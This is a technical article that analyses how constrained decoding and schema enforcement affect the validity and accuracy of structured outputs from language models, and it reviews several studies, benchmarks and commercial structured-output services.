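A reasoning field in the JSON gives the model room to reason, but small models may reason poorly there. With a mask in both cases, Llama 3 8B solved 2.0 percent of the last-letter puzzles when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71.0 percent when it reasoned in ordinary text first. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3 and 95.7 percent. However, Kurt got 77 percent from Llama 3 8B with the reasoning inside the JSON. The difference may be due to a worked example in Kurt's prompt, which the other prompt lacked, but adding examples didn't consistently help the Qwen models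 that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues built on their theorem, keeps the reasoning outside the constrained text. The model starts without a mask. The decoder turns the mask on when the model writes an opening marker such as `<<` and off when it writes `>>`. The mask can therefore also constrain formulas that the model writes while reasoning.

They tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of names and numbers, where the answer is a formula. Averaging their results over nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters gives these percentages of correct formulas:

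| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Reasoning first | 31.6 | 36.7 |

On average, the mask did no harm when the models answered directly, and it helped more when they reasoned first. Masked direct answers scored lower than unmasked reasoning (28.3 against 31.6) because the reasoning was missing, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that the mask was harmful. In one rental problem, a model that reasoned without a mask wrote a formula containing `total_seconds()`, a function that the grammar doesn't allow. With CRANE, it wrote a correct formula.

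CRANE works only if the model writes the opening marker. *Thinking before constraining*, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), also lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token. In their October experiments, the trigger was a token that normally ends the model's reply. Instead of stopping there, the decoder turned on the mask and had the model write a JSON answer, which usually added fewer than 15 tokens. The results are in the table of last-letter scores.

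Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the method in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, runs the model twice. The model first writes a solution without constraints, then reads the problem and this draft and writes the structured answer under the mask. Reading the draft makes the model give less probability to tokens that the mask blocks.

| GSM8K, correct and valid (%) | Ordinary mask | Draft, then mask |
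|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 |

The average score over six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. On GSM8K, a single draft reached 78 percent, more than the 73 percent averaged by a majority vote over 13 masked answers.

A smaller model can do the formatting. On GSM8K, a 7B model that drafted the answers and a 1.5B model that formatted them scored about 91 percent together, more than the 14B model did with an ordinary mask. But the formatting step doesn't independently check the mathematics, so if the draft ends with the wrong number, a faithful conversion puts that number into valid JSON.

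Lee and colleagues also tried a second run for formatting, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points with built-in reasoning and 6.8 with the second run. The second run roughly doubles the number of tokens, but unlike built-in reasoning, it recovered much of the writing quality that most models lost when they had to write in LaTeX.

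### A schema for self-criticism

Constraining the reasoning itself can cause a different problem. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions that required facts from two passages mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a critique of its attempt and tried again, making up to five attempts in all.

In one condition, the criticism was free text. In the other, Outlines enforced a schema with an error type and a rule for avoiding the error. There were five error types: looking in the wrong passage, missing the fact that links the two passages, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong conclusion, and giving the right answer in the wrong format.

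All the structured criticisms fitted the schema, but accuracy on the 100 questions fell from 50 percent with free-text criticism to 38 percent. The model missed 23 questions it had previously solved and solved 11 it had previously missed. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for a loss is only moderate.

In 96 of the 100 first criticisms, the model identified the format of its answer as the problem. For 58 questions, it repeated this diagnosis on every attempt and never checked its facts or logic for mistakes. In one case, it gave this diagnosis twice before identifying that it had used the wrong passage, and then it answered correctly.

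Zhou suggests that following the schema left the model with too little capacity for reasoning, but did not measure this directly. Besides applying the mask, the structured condition introduced the list of error types and told the model to report only the earliest error, so the model may have blamed the format because the list offered that option. A run with the same list and instructions but no mask would show how much of the failure the mask caused.

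## Calendar bookings with valid fields and wrong values

A test with calendar bookings seems cleaner at first than Zhou's experiment, because the model produced the same kind of record with and without a mask, and every record was valid. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for a phone, 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Each request stated the length, attendee, topic, date and start time. The model had to write a JSON object that named the tool `create_calendar_event` and filled in six arguments, those five and a title.

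One condition used a prompt instruction to produce JSON, and the other used a mask to enforce the schema. A program then checked every argument except the title against the request.

| Out of 200 bookings | JSON by prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several arguments wrong | 2 | 2 |

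Correct bookings fell from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under the mask, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but wrote a duration of 180 minutes. The schema requires the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar program would accept the booking and block out three hours.

The errors don't fit well with Ray's suggestion that small models have little capacity to solve a task and format the answer at the same time. The model only had to copy values from the request. If formatting had used up its capacity, errors should also have increased in arguments other than the duration, but the model made fewer topic errors with the mask than without it. The duration is the only argument written as a bare number instead of text in quotation marks, so the errors may come from how the model or the engine handled numbers.

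### Why the mask should have changed nothing

An exact mask leaves a greedy answer unchanged if the answer was already permitted. If the unmasked tokens are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the mask permits them all, then at each step $t$,

$$\arg\max_{v \in A(y_{<t})} p(v \mid y_{<t}) \;=\; \arg\max_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}) \;=\; y_t,$$

so the two runs write the same text from beginning to end. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, call a decoder minimally invasive if it reproduces every valid output that the model would have given to the same prompt without a constraint.

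All 200 of the prompted bookings were valid. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, a minimally invasive mask would therefore have left them unchanged, with 183 correct. Instead, at least 87 of those 183 became wrong.

Random sampling doesn't explain the loss either. Two samples of 200 bookings would typically differ by only about three percentage points at this level of accuracy. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues implies that a mask that permits the correct bookings should not have lowered average accuracy if all other conditions were identical.

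Another experiment is consistent with the argument. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks the chosen function and its arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote only valid calls without a mask, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised validity from 84.5 to 100 percent and accuracy from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. A mask lowered Llama's score on school arithmetic by 25.3 points, but Verma did not report how many of the unmasked answers fitted the schema, so the argument can't be applied to that result.

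### What may have differed in the calendar test

The two conditions must have differed in something besides the removal of invalid answers. Ray doesn't report enough to identify the other difference, but there are three main possibilities.

One possibility is that the grammar rejected strings that the validator accepted. A JSON validator ignores line breaks and field order, while an engine may permit only one layout. The prompt mentions the duration first, but the schema lists it fourth, just after the start time. If the engine enforced the schema's order, different text may have preceded the duration when the model generated it. The validator may also have ignored an introductory sentence or a Markdown code fence before the JSON, which a mask would block at the first step. Extra text after the JSON would matter less, because the booking is complete by then.

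Restrictions on layout can change the values a model writes. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a model describing a person in JSON gave an age of 32. A crude mask then blocked tokens that join two parts of the format, such as a space and a quotation mark, although the resulting text would have been valid. The model had to put tabs in unusual places, and the age became 35. Neither age is wrong, since the prompt didn't specify one, but on tasks with a right answer, such restrictions can sharply reduce accuracy. Mistral 7B solved 41.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems in JSON without a mask. It solved 30.8 percent with a mask that blocked these joining tokens, 10.0 percent with one that permitted only some of them, and 41.8 percent with one that permitted them all.

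Engines therefore need testing on both valid and invalid examples. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) passes an engine on a test case only if the engine permits every valid example and blocks every invalid one. Ray gives the full calendar schema but not the engine's rules for spacing and field order.

The second possibility is that the two conditions used different prompts. Ray's printed prompt asks for JSON and names the tool, but it doesn't include `duration_minutes`, `start_time` or any other field name. The schema requires these exact names, grouped under `arguments`, and forbids any others. A small model is unlikely to guess all of them correctly 200 times in a row, so the prompted condition probably used a fuller prompt than the printed one. If the masked condition used only the printed prompt, the model was filling in fields that it had never seen described. Ray defines the "constraint tax"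 as the accuracy lost to a constraint when the model and the problems are held fixed, but doesn't mention the prompt.

The third possible explanation is a difference in sampling or software. Ray doesn't state the sampling temperature. The test program was designed to run unconstrained models in MLX, a library for Apple computers, and constrained ones in vLLM or SGLang. Both calendar conditions ran on an ordinary commercial GPU, but Ray doesn't say whether they ran in the same program. Software alone is unlikely to explain such a large loss. When Verma switched the low-level code for one part of the model's computation, the wording of 55 percent of Qwen3-8B's greedy answers to arithmetic problems changed, but accuracy differed by only 2.4 points.

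Of the three explanations, a difference in prompts is the most likely, because the field names are missing. Ray's program stored the prompt and raw output of every run, so those records should settle the question. Until they are checked, the calendar test is good evidence that valid bookings can often be wrong, but weak evidence that the mask caused the errors.

### Visible failures that became valid answers

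In Ray's larger experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short problems in five formats, for a total of 15,000 answers. The problems covered arithmetic, last letters, true-or-false logic, tool calls, and tracking who holds a key after two swaps. The main comparison is between 3,000 answers for which the prompt requested JSON and 3,000 for which a mask enforced a schema with a single answer field.

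Validity rose from 61.5 to 100 percent, while answer accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. These figures and the share of valid but wrong answers make it possible to divide the outputs into four groups:

| Share of outputs (%) | JSON by prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid, but with the right answer | 7.7 | 0 |
| Invalid and wrong | 30.8 | 0 |

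A program that accepts only valid JSON would have received almost the same number of right answers with or without the mask. Without the mask, it would have rejected 38.5 percent of the outputs, and 80 percent of those it accepted would have been wrong. With the mask, it would have accepted every output, and 89 percent would have been wrong. It would therefore have accepted more wrong answers with the mask, both because more outputs were valid and because a larger share of the valid ones were wrong.

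The key-holder problems raise the same doubt as the calendar test. Without the mask, 98.7 percent of the 600 answers were valid, including all the correct ones. If nothing else had changed, a mask that admitted every valid answer would have preserved all the correct ones. But accuracy fell from 29.0 percent without the mask to 16.5 percent with it, a net loss of 75 correct answers. Both conditions ran in vLLM this time, so the remaining possible causes are the prompt, the sampling settings and the strictness of the grammar.

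The argument doesn't apply to the arithmetic problems, because two thirds of the prompted answers were invalid. Accuracy on them fell from 32.2 to 5.3 percent. A schema with only an answer field leaves no room for working, which is known to lower accuracy. In a smaller study of four models, Ray found that adding a reasoning field raised accuracy from 26.8 to 36.5 percent. We can learn almost nothing from the letter puzzles and tool calls, because the models got at most 0.5 percent of them right in either condition.

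The average also doesn't show how much the schema's effect varied by model. With the schema, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 11.9 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20.0. SmolLM2-1.7B improved, by about six points if the averages are consistent, but the constraint tax counts any gain as zero. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent, so the loss was not limited to the smallest models.

### Prices, function calls and an empty email

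*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt, extracting details from a business card and calling functions. Each model did every task without a mask, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. All runs used greedy decoding and the same model library, which makes the effect of the mask easier to isolate. Both engines made every output valid, and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly rose.

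| Model | Valid without a mask | Accuracy: no mask | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The last row also tests the identical-output argument. Qwen3-4B's answers were all valid without a mask, and XGrammar left its score unchanged. Outlines lowered the score by 0.001, which suggests that it changed at least one valid answer, perhaps by disallowing its layout.

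With so few tasks, one task can account for a model's whole improvement. Phi-4-mini's only invalid output was the receipt, where it wrote prices as text. Qwen3-0.6B made the same kind of mistake. The schema required the number `4.98`, but the models wrote `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`. A mask blocks the opening quotation mark, so the model has to start with a digit. This raised the receipt's score from 0 to 1, which is one fourteenth of the total and matches both models' gain with XGrammar. Both models had already read the amounts correctly, so the mask only corrected their format.

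Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required at least one call, so the mask let the model stop after the first. A minimum of two would have forced another call, but the model could have searched again instead of sending the email. That minimum would also have forced an unwanted call whenever a request needed only one.

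Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and scored 1.0, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan gave half the score for choosing the right functions and half for including the required arguments, whatever they contained. By that rule, the 180-minute booking for Leo would also have scored 1.0. Chavan compared individual values with an answer key only in the three extraction tasks, so the high accuracy in the table doesn't rule out errors like those in the calendar test.

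### Wrong arguments in models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at a time, not necessarily from left to right. An ordinary mask doesn't work for them, because tokens that are each permitted separately may be invalid together. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that fills the two positions independently could choose a point for both and write "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this by choosing among complete strings that a finite-state machine accepts.

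On real user requests from the Berkeley benchmark, with greedy decoding and calls in JSON, the constraint raised the share of Dream-7B's calls that fitted the schema from 86.7 to 100 percent, and accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent. The remaining 28.5 percent of calls were valid but wrong by the benchmark's answer key, up from 22.8 percent without the constraint. In net terms, about 57 percent of the invalid calls became right and the rest became valid but wrong.

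The constraint repaired calls that misspelled an argument as `ddirected_by`, wrote `PerPage` for `perPage`, or invented a function called `todo.complete`. It could not repair the following calls, which also fitted their schemas:

| Request | The model's call | Expected call |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in Yosemite National Park, at Mariposa, CA | location: "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA" | location: "Mariposa, CA" |
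| Set the air conditioner to cool mode | wind strength: HIGH, target temperature: 24 | wind strength: MID, no target temperature |
| Sales tax on a purchase in San Francisco, California | state: CA | state: CA, county and city: San Francisco |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. A weather service might well understand the longer location, and the user had not asked for any particular wind strength. The invented target temperature would change what the machine does, and leaving out the county and city could produce the wrong tax. Requiring those two fields would fix this request, but it would force the model to invent a city whenever the user didn't mention one.

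Calls to web services show similar gaps on a larger scale. Maninger and colleagues built masks for four services, including Google Calendar. With these masks, an average of 28 percent of calls were correct when models wrote the whole call, and 57 percent when the prompt supplied the address and method. In the easier version, about 85 percent of the calls ran, so roughly 28 percent ran but didn't do what the task required. Adding the service's documentation to the prompt caused another kind of error, in which models included legal options that the task didn't need, such as a setting that formats the service's reply for human readers.

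A stricter schema can block some wrong values, but the model may then write other wrong ones. If the calendar schema limited meetings to 120 minutes, a model that had already written "18" could not add the zero and could book 18 minutes instead. A mask that permitted only numbers found in the request would block 180 for Leo's meeting. It would still permit numbers from the date or start time, and if the user asked for "half an hour", it would block 30 unless that number appeared elsewhere in the request.

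### Measuring validity and correctness separately

A log that records only validity would show 100 percent for both versions of the calendar test. Ray recommends also recording how many answers are right, how many are both right and usable by the program, and how many are valid but wrong. Verma advises checking the function and arguments of a tool call separately from its format. Both approaches need test requests with known correct answers, because the schema doesn't contain those answers.

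It also helps to score each argument separately. In the calendar test, nearly every failure was in the duration, but a developer who saw only the overall accuracy of 48.0 percent might conclude that the model was useless for the job. With separate scores, the developer could check the duration against the request, or have the user confirm it, and keep the rest of the system.

To find out whether a mask is responsible for a loss, a developer can apply the identical-output argument directly:

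1. Run the model with and without the mask, using greedy decoding, the same software and exactly the same prompt. Lee's test program refuses to start if the prompts differ by a single byte.
2. Feed each unmasked output through the grammar, token by token, and note the first token that it refuses.
3. Compare the two outputs for each request.

If the grammar rejects a space, a code mark or a field that comes too early, the layout rules are too strict and the developer can loosen them. If it accepts the whole unmasked output but the masked output is different, something other than the grammar caused the difference, such as the software. Verma found that repeated greedy runs on the same setup changed just under 1 percent of the texts, so a few such differences are normal, but a change in 87 of 200 bookings would need another explanation.

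## Extraction from long documents through commercial services

A customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sends a document and a schema, and the company builds the grammar and runs the decoder. The customer sees only the result, so they have to rely on the company's documentation to find out what the mask enforces. A developer who runs a model on their own computers can instead test an output against the grammar and see which token it rejects.

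### Promises and exceptions

OpenAI's guide, as of 26 August 2026, promises that the model will always follow the schema, never omitting a required field or inventing a value outside a fixed list. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, as of 25 October 2026, makes a similar guarantee and adds that developers need no retries for schema violations. Google's *Structured outputs*, as of 11 October 2026, also promises output that follows the schema, but tells developers to check the values and prepare for answers that fit the schema but are wrong.

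OpenAI and Anthropic don't guarantee that an answer will follow the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches the token limit. OpenAI reports a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic reports it as a stop reason but returns the same success code as for a normal answer, so a program has to check the stop reason. An answer that reaches the token limit may break off in the middle of the JSON, which is a particular risk with long documents.

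Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that Claude's output will match the capitalization in a list of permitted values. If a schema permits "Conversation Topic 1", "Conversation Topic 2" and "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" without any error. Strictly speaking, this is an invented label, and a program that looks for an exact match won't find one.

Two other Anthropic rules affect schemas with a reasoning field. Claude may refuse to fill in a field for its step-by-step reasoning, so Anthropic suggests requesting a short explanation instead. Claude also writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after a required answer, too late to improve it. Claude's built-in reasoning avoids both problems because the grammar doesn't apply to it.

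Each company supports only part of JSON Schema:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to prepare the grammar | none |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | yes | no | yes |
| Fields the model may leave out | no | yes | yes |

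Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes an update that added self-referring schemas and limits on numeric values. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, but gives no numbers. In a forum post, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer complained that this leads to a lot of trial and error. Anthropic has further limits that it doesn't publish, so a schema can meet every limit in the table and still be too complex.

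The limits also change. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, quotes an earlier maximum of 100 fields and 5 levels of nesting.

If a schema uses an unsupported rule, OpenAI and Anthropic return an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by removing the rule before they send the schema. For example, they turn "a number of at least 100" into "a number" and mention the minimum in the field's description. The mask doesn't enforce the removed rule, but some of the libraries check the answer against it afterward.

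### 35 documents, 210 extractions

*ExtractBench*, which Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI published in February 2026, tested these services on real documents. It has 35 PDF files with 2,076 pages in total, and one schema for each of five document types. People spent about 68 hours writing the correct answers. The last column gives the share of valid outputs when the schema appeared only in the prompt.

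| Documents | Number | Average pages | Fields in the schema | Average tokens in the correct answer | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3,416 | 90 |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 883 | 67 |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 25,366 | 39 |
| Résumés | 7 | 3 | 31 | 3,222 | 62 |
| Financial filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 24,418 | 0 |

The research papers have a small schema but very long answers, because one field is a list of every work the paper cites.

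Ferguson and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model processed each document once, for a total of 210 extractions. They then repeated all 210 with the companies' structured output modes.

Without a mask, none of the 42 attempts at the financial filings gave valid output. In 20, the model wrote a comma before a closing bracket, as in `{"revenue": 5,}`, which JSON doesn't allow. In 19, it returned nothing usable. Structured mode also gave no valid output in 42 attempts, although a mask prevents stray commas and should have made many of them valid. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the grammar exceeded the companies' internal limits, or that the long list of required fields used up the token allowance. They don't report how many attempts failed for each reason.

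In structured mode, the total number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Résumés account for 26 of the 30 lost outputs, because all three companies rejected the résumé schema. The Claude models also stopped producing valid output for research papers. Anthropic did not accept PDFs longer than 100 pages, so the Claude models could not process the credit agreements in either mode.

### Accuracy when the company accepts the schema

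Ferguson and colleagues' results for the OpenAI and Google models don't show that structured mode lowers accuracy on the three schemas that still worked, although the paper concludes that it lowers accuracy as well as validity. The table gives the percentage of fields that passed their check, counting every field of an invalid output as failed.

| Model | Credit agreements: prompt | Structured | Research papers: prompt | Structured | Sports: prompt | Structured |
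|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 54.2 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6 | 88.5 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 6.2 | 51.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Together, these models passed 525 of 1,144 fields with the prompt and 588 with structured mode. Most of the gain came from the two GPT models on research papers, where they had often returned nothing without a mask. Rejected schemas caused the drop in the overall score.

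The main evidence that accuracy fell on valid output is GPT-5's score on credit agreements, which dropped from 86.9 to 70.0 percent, a loss of 22 fields. Each agreement has 13 fields, so two invalid outputs in structured mode would explain nearly the whole loss. GPT-5's outputs for all ten agreements were valid in the first run, but Ferguson and colleagues don't report how many were valid in the second, so it is unclear whether any valid output became less accurate.

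A change in the prompt is a plausible cause of the worse results in structured mode. The schema moved from the prompt to a separate setting, and Anthropic, for one, then adds its own instructions about the format. The proof that a mask can't make a permitted correct answer less likely assumes that the prompt stays the same, so it doesn't cover this comparison. Another proposed explanation, that keeping track of the grammar leaves the model with less capacity for the document, is unlikely because a separate program keeps track of the grammar.

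Valid outputs often contained errors even without a mask. The sports results had the highest validity, at 90 percent, but only 12.5 percent of their fields passed. The 12.5 percent exaggerates the errors, because the benchmark could fail a whole list of athletes over a difference in structure even when most of the values in it were right.

### Newer models and larger schemas

In July 2026, the company LlamaIndex published a separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*. It has 370 documents and covers newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. LlamaIndex's own product ranked first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. Neither benchmark tested the models that the companies now use in their guides, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

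Large schemas still caused failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35 documents with more than 150 fields, including a tax form with only 152. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a much smaller open model running under XGrammar, completed all 35 with an F1 of 87.8. A mask can therefore handle schemas of this size, and Gemini's failure probably came from a limit in Google's service.

On documents of more than 50 pages, 83.7 percent of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct, but it found only 26.5 percent of the values it should have found, leaving out whole records. A schema can require a list of transactions, but it doesn't specify how many transactions a given document contains, so a list that stops after page ten still satisfies the schema.

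Some wrong values did appear in the document. On a form listing medical claims, GPT-5.4 Nano gave the patient's name as "RECIPIENT NAME", a column heading. LlamaIndex ran the model with strict enforcement off, but enforcing the schema would not have prevented this error, and neither would a mask that permitted only phrases from the form.

### Rules that connect several fields

JSON Schema describes most fields separately, by type, range or permitted values. It has no keyword for comparing the values of two fields, so a schema can't require a contract to end after it starts, or the items on an invoice to add up to the total. For short lists of labels, a developer can write out the permitted combinations, such as each country with its currency. Dates have too many combinations to list this way. A single year has $365 \times 366 / 2 = 66{,}795$ pairs in which the end date isn't before the start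 date, but OpenAI allows only 1,000 listed values per schema.

A decoder could enforce such a rule if a program built the mask for the end date after the model had written the start date. But enforcing a rule can hide a mistake. Suppose an invoice lists items of 120, 80 and 10 with a total of 210, and the model leaves out the last item. If a mask forced the total to match the items, the model would write 200 and the record would look consistent. Without that mask, the model can copy 210 from the invoice, and a program that adds up the extracted items will find that they fall 10 short.

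Many developers write these checks in Pydantic, a Python library that validates data against declared fields and can run any other test the developer writes. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with Pydantic schemas. Verma put the schemas only in the prompt, so the study doesn't measure constrained decoding. It is still relevant because checks that compare fields have to run after generation, whether or not decoding is constrained.

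The models listed the people, places and other entities needed to answer a question, gathered facts about them, and then answered. Four checks compared fields within the output. For example, the stated number of entities had to equal the length of the list, and a confidence score had to match its category, such as "high". If an answer failed a check, the program sent the error message back to the model and let it retry up to three times.

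Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and Verma's program attributed none of the failures to a check across fields. The models seem to have handled these checks well, though the program recorded only one main cause per failure and could have missed some violations. The rules were also easy, and the prompt described them. Counting the entries in a list the model has just written is much simpler than reconciling a 60-page financial report. A list can also pass such a check and still be wrong, and the study didn't test whether the lists were correct.

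The most common failure, with 681 cases, was JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences. With the fences removed, only 48 percent of these answers passed, and most of the rest contained text that exceeded the length limits. A mask would have prevented the fences, but text length would still have needed a check afterwards on Anthropic's service, which doesn't enforce length limits.

In another failure, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for a building named after its address, although identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter. A mask would block the first 8, but it would not ensure that the model used the same identifier in every document. The model could write `building_888_7th_avenue` for one document and `seventh_avenue_888` for another. Both fit the rule, but a database would treat them as two buildings.

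### Required fields when the document is silent

In one of Anthropic's examples, the schema requires a customer name, but the input is only "Invoice #12345, Date: 2024-01-15, Total: $500.00". The model can leave the name empty, write "not stated" or make up a customer, and all three are valid under the schema. Google's recipe example handles a similar gap better. The recipe doesn't mention a preparation time, and the sample answer leaves out that optional field.

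*PhantomFill*, whose forms included fields for information missing from the input, also compared answer formats. In one test, models saw social media posts with like and reply counts but not the replies, and had to report what people thought. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or in JSON that required an answer. The table shows how often they invented an opinion.

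| Model | Prose (%) | JSON with an empty option (%) | JSON without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 almost always indicated that it had no replies to judge. Including an empty option in the JSON worked just as well for GPT-5.5 but hardly helped Sonnet.

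Haiku might not score zero on a service that enforces the schema. All the commercial models received the schema only in the prompt, and Haiku broke it every time, and Opus in most of its trials, by explaining in prose why it couldn't answer. A token mask would block that explanation unless the company treated it as a refusal.

Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters also answered under a real mask. When the mask didn't allow empty fields, they invented answers in 98 to 100 percent of trials. When it allowed any field to be empty, they still invented an opinion in all 203 outputs, always filling in the sentiment, the themes and the sample reaction. They left the level of controversy empty 12 times, after filling in everything else. The same models had done no better when the schema was only in the prompt, so the mask doesn't seem to be the cause.

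An empty option is therefore necessary but not always enough, as with "None" in a list of tools. It is also harder to provide in a large schema. Anthropic allows 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types, such as a number or null, so at most 40 fields can have an empty option in one of these ways. A list of labels can include "not stated" without counting towards these limits, and a text field can hold the same words, but a field for an amount of money can't. When a schema is too complex, Anthropic advises making more fields required, which may lead the model to invent more values.

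OpenAI sets no such limit on null, but it requires the top level of a schema to be a single record. A schema that allows either an invoice or a note that the document isn't an invoice must therefore put that choice inside a field of the record.

Some developers tell the model to write a placeholder when information is missing. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models to write "#" in a required text field if the image doesn't contain the information, which a program can recognise. For a field with a fixed list of values, the model is told to use the first value if the schema has no default. If the list is "positive", "neutral", "negative", a model following this instruction outputs "positive" for every image without an opinion, and a program can't tell these outputs from real positive opinions.

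## Answers supported by verbatim quotations

A filled-in schema gives a value but doesn't show which part of the document it came from. A model can instead answer in ordinary prose and attach an exact quotation to each claim. The mask applies only to the quotations, where it prevents the model from inventing text. A reader can check each claim against a sentence or two without opening the document, but still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

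### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented GopherCite, an early system of this kind from the company DeepMind. They built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model text from the pages that come back. The model writes a claim, then the title of one page, then a quotation from that page. Special marks separate the three parts, and the decoder changes its rule whenever the model writes one:

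- In the claim, the mask permits every token.
- In the title, it permits only the exact title of a page in the prompt.
- In the quotation, it permits only tokens that keep the quotation an unbroken stretch of the supplied text, or the mark that closes it.

The model makes a claim and then has to find a quotation for it, so the mask has no effect on the claim. After a short round of fine-tuning, the model copied quotations exactly about 75 percent of the time even without the mask. The mask was an incomplete prototype, so Menick and colleagues also penalised inexact quotations during later training.

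Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply. They also judged whether it was supported, meaning the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. For a question about a poem, GopherCite gave the plausible answer "Saturday 17th March, 1977", but the quoted verse contained no date. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this answer, but the answer didn't explain why.

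Quoting exactly didn't ensure that answers were plausible and supported. On 121 requests for explanations, the original Gopher, with worked examples in the prompt and the mask on, gave answers that were both 20.7 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 36.4 percent. Menick and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict the raters' preferences. Using this model to pick the best of 64 answers raised the rate to 57.9 percent, and further training against its scores brought the best result to 66.9 percent. On 115 short factual questions, picking the best of 64 raised the rate from 50.4 to 80.0 percent, close to the 83.5 percent for reference answers and evidence from human annotators.

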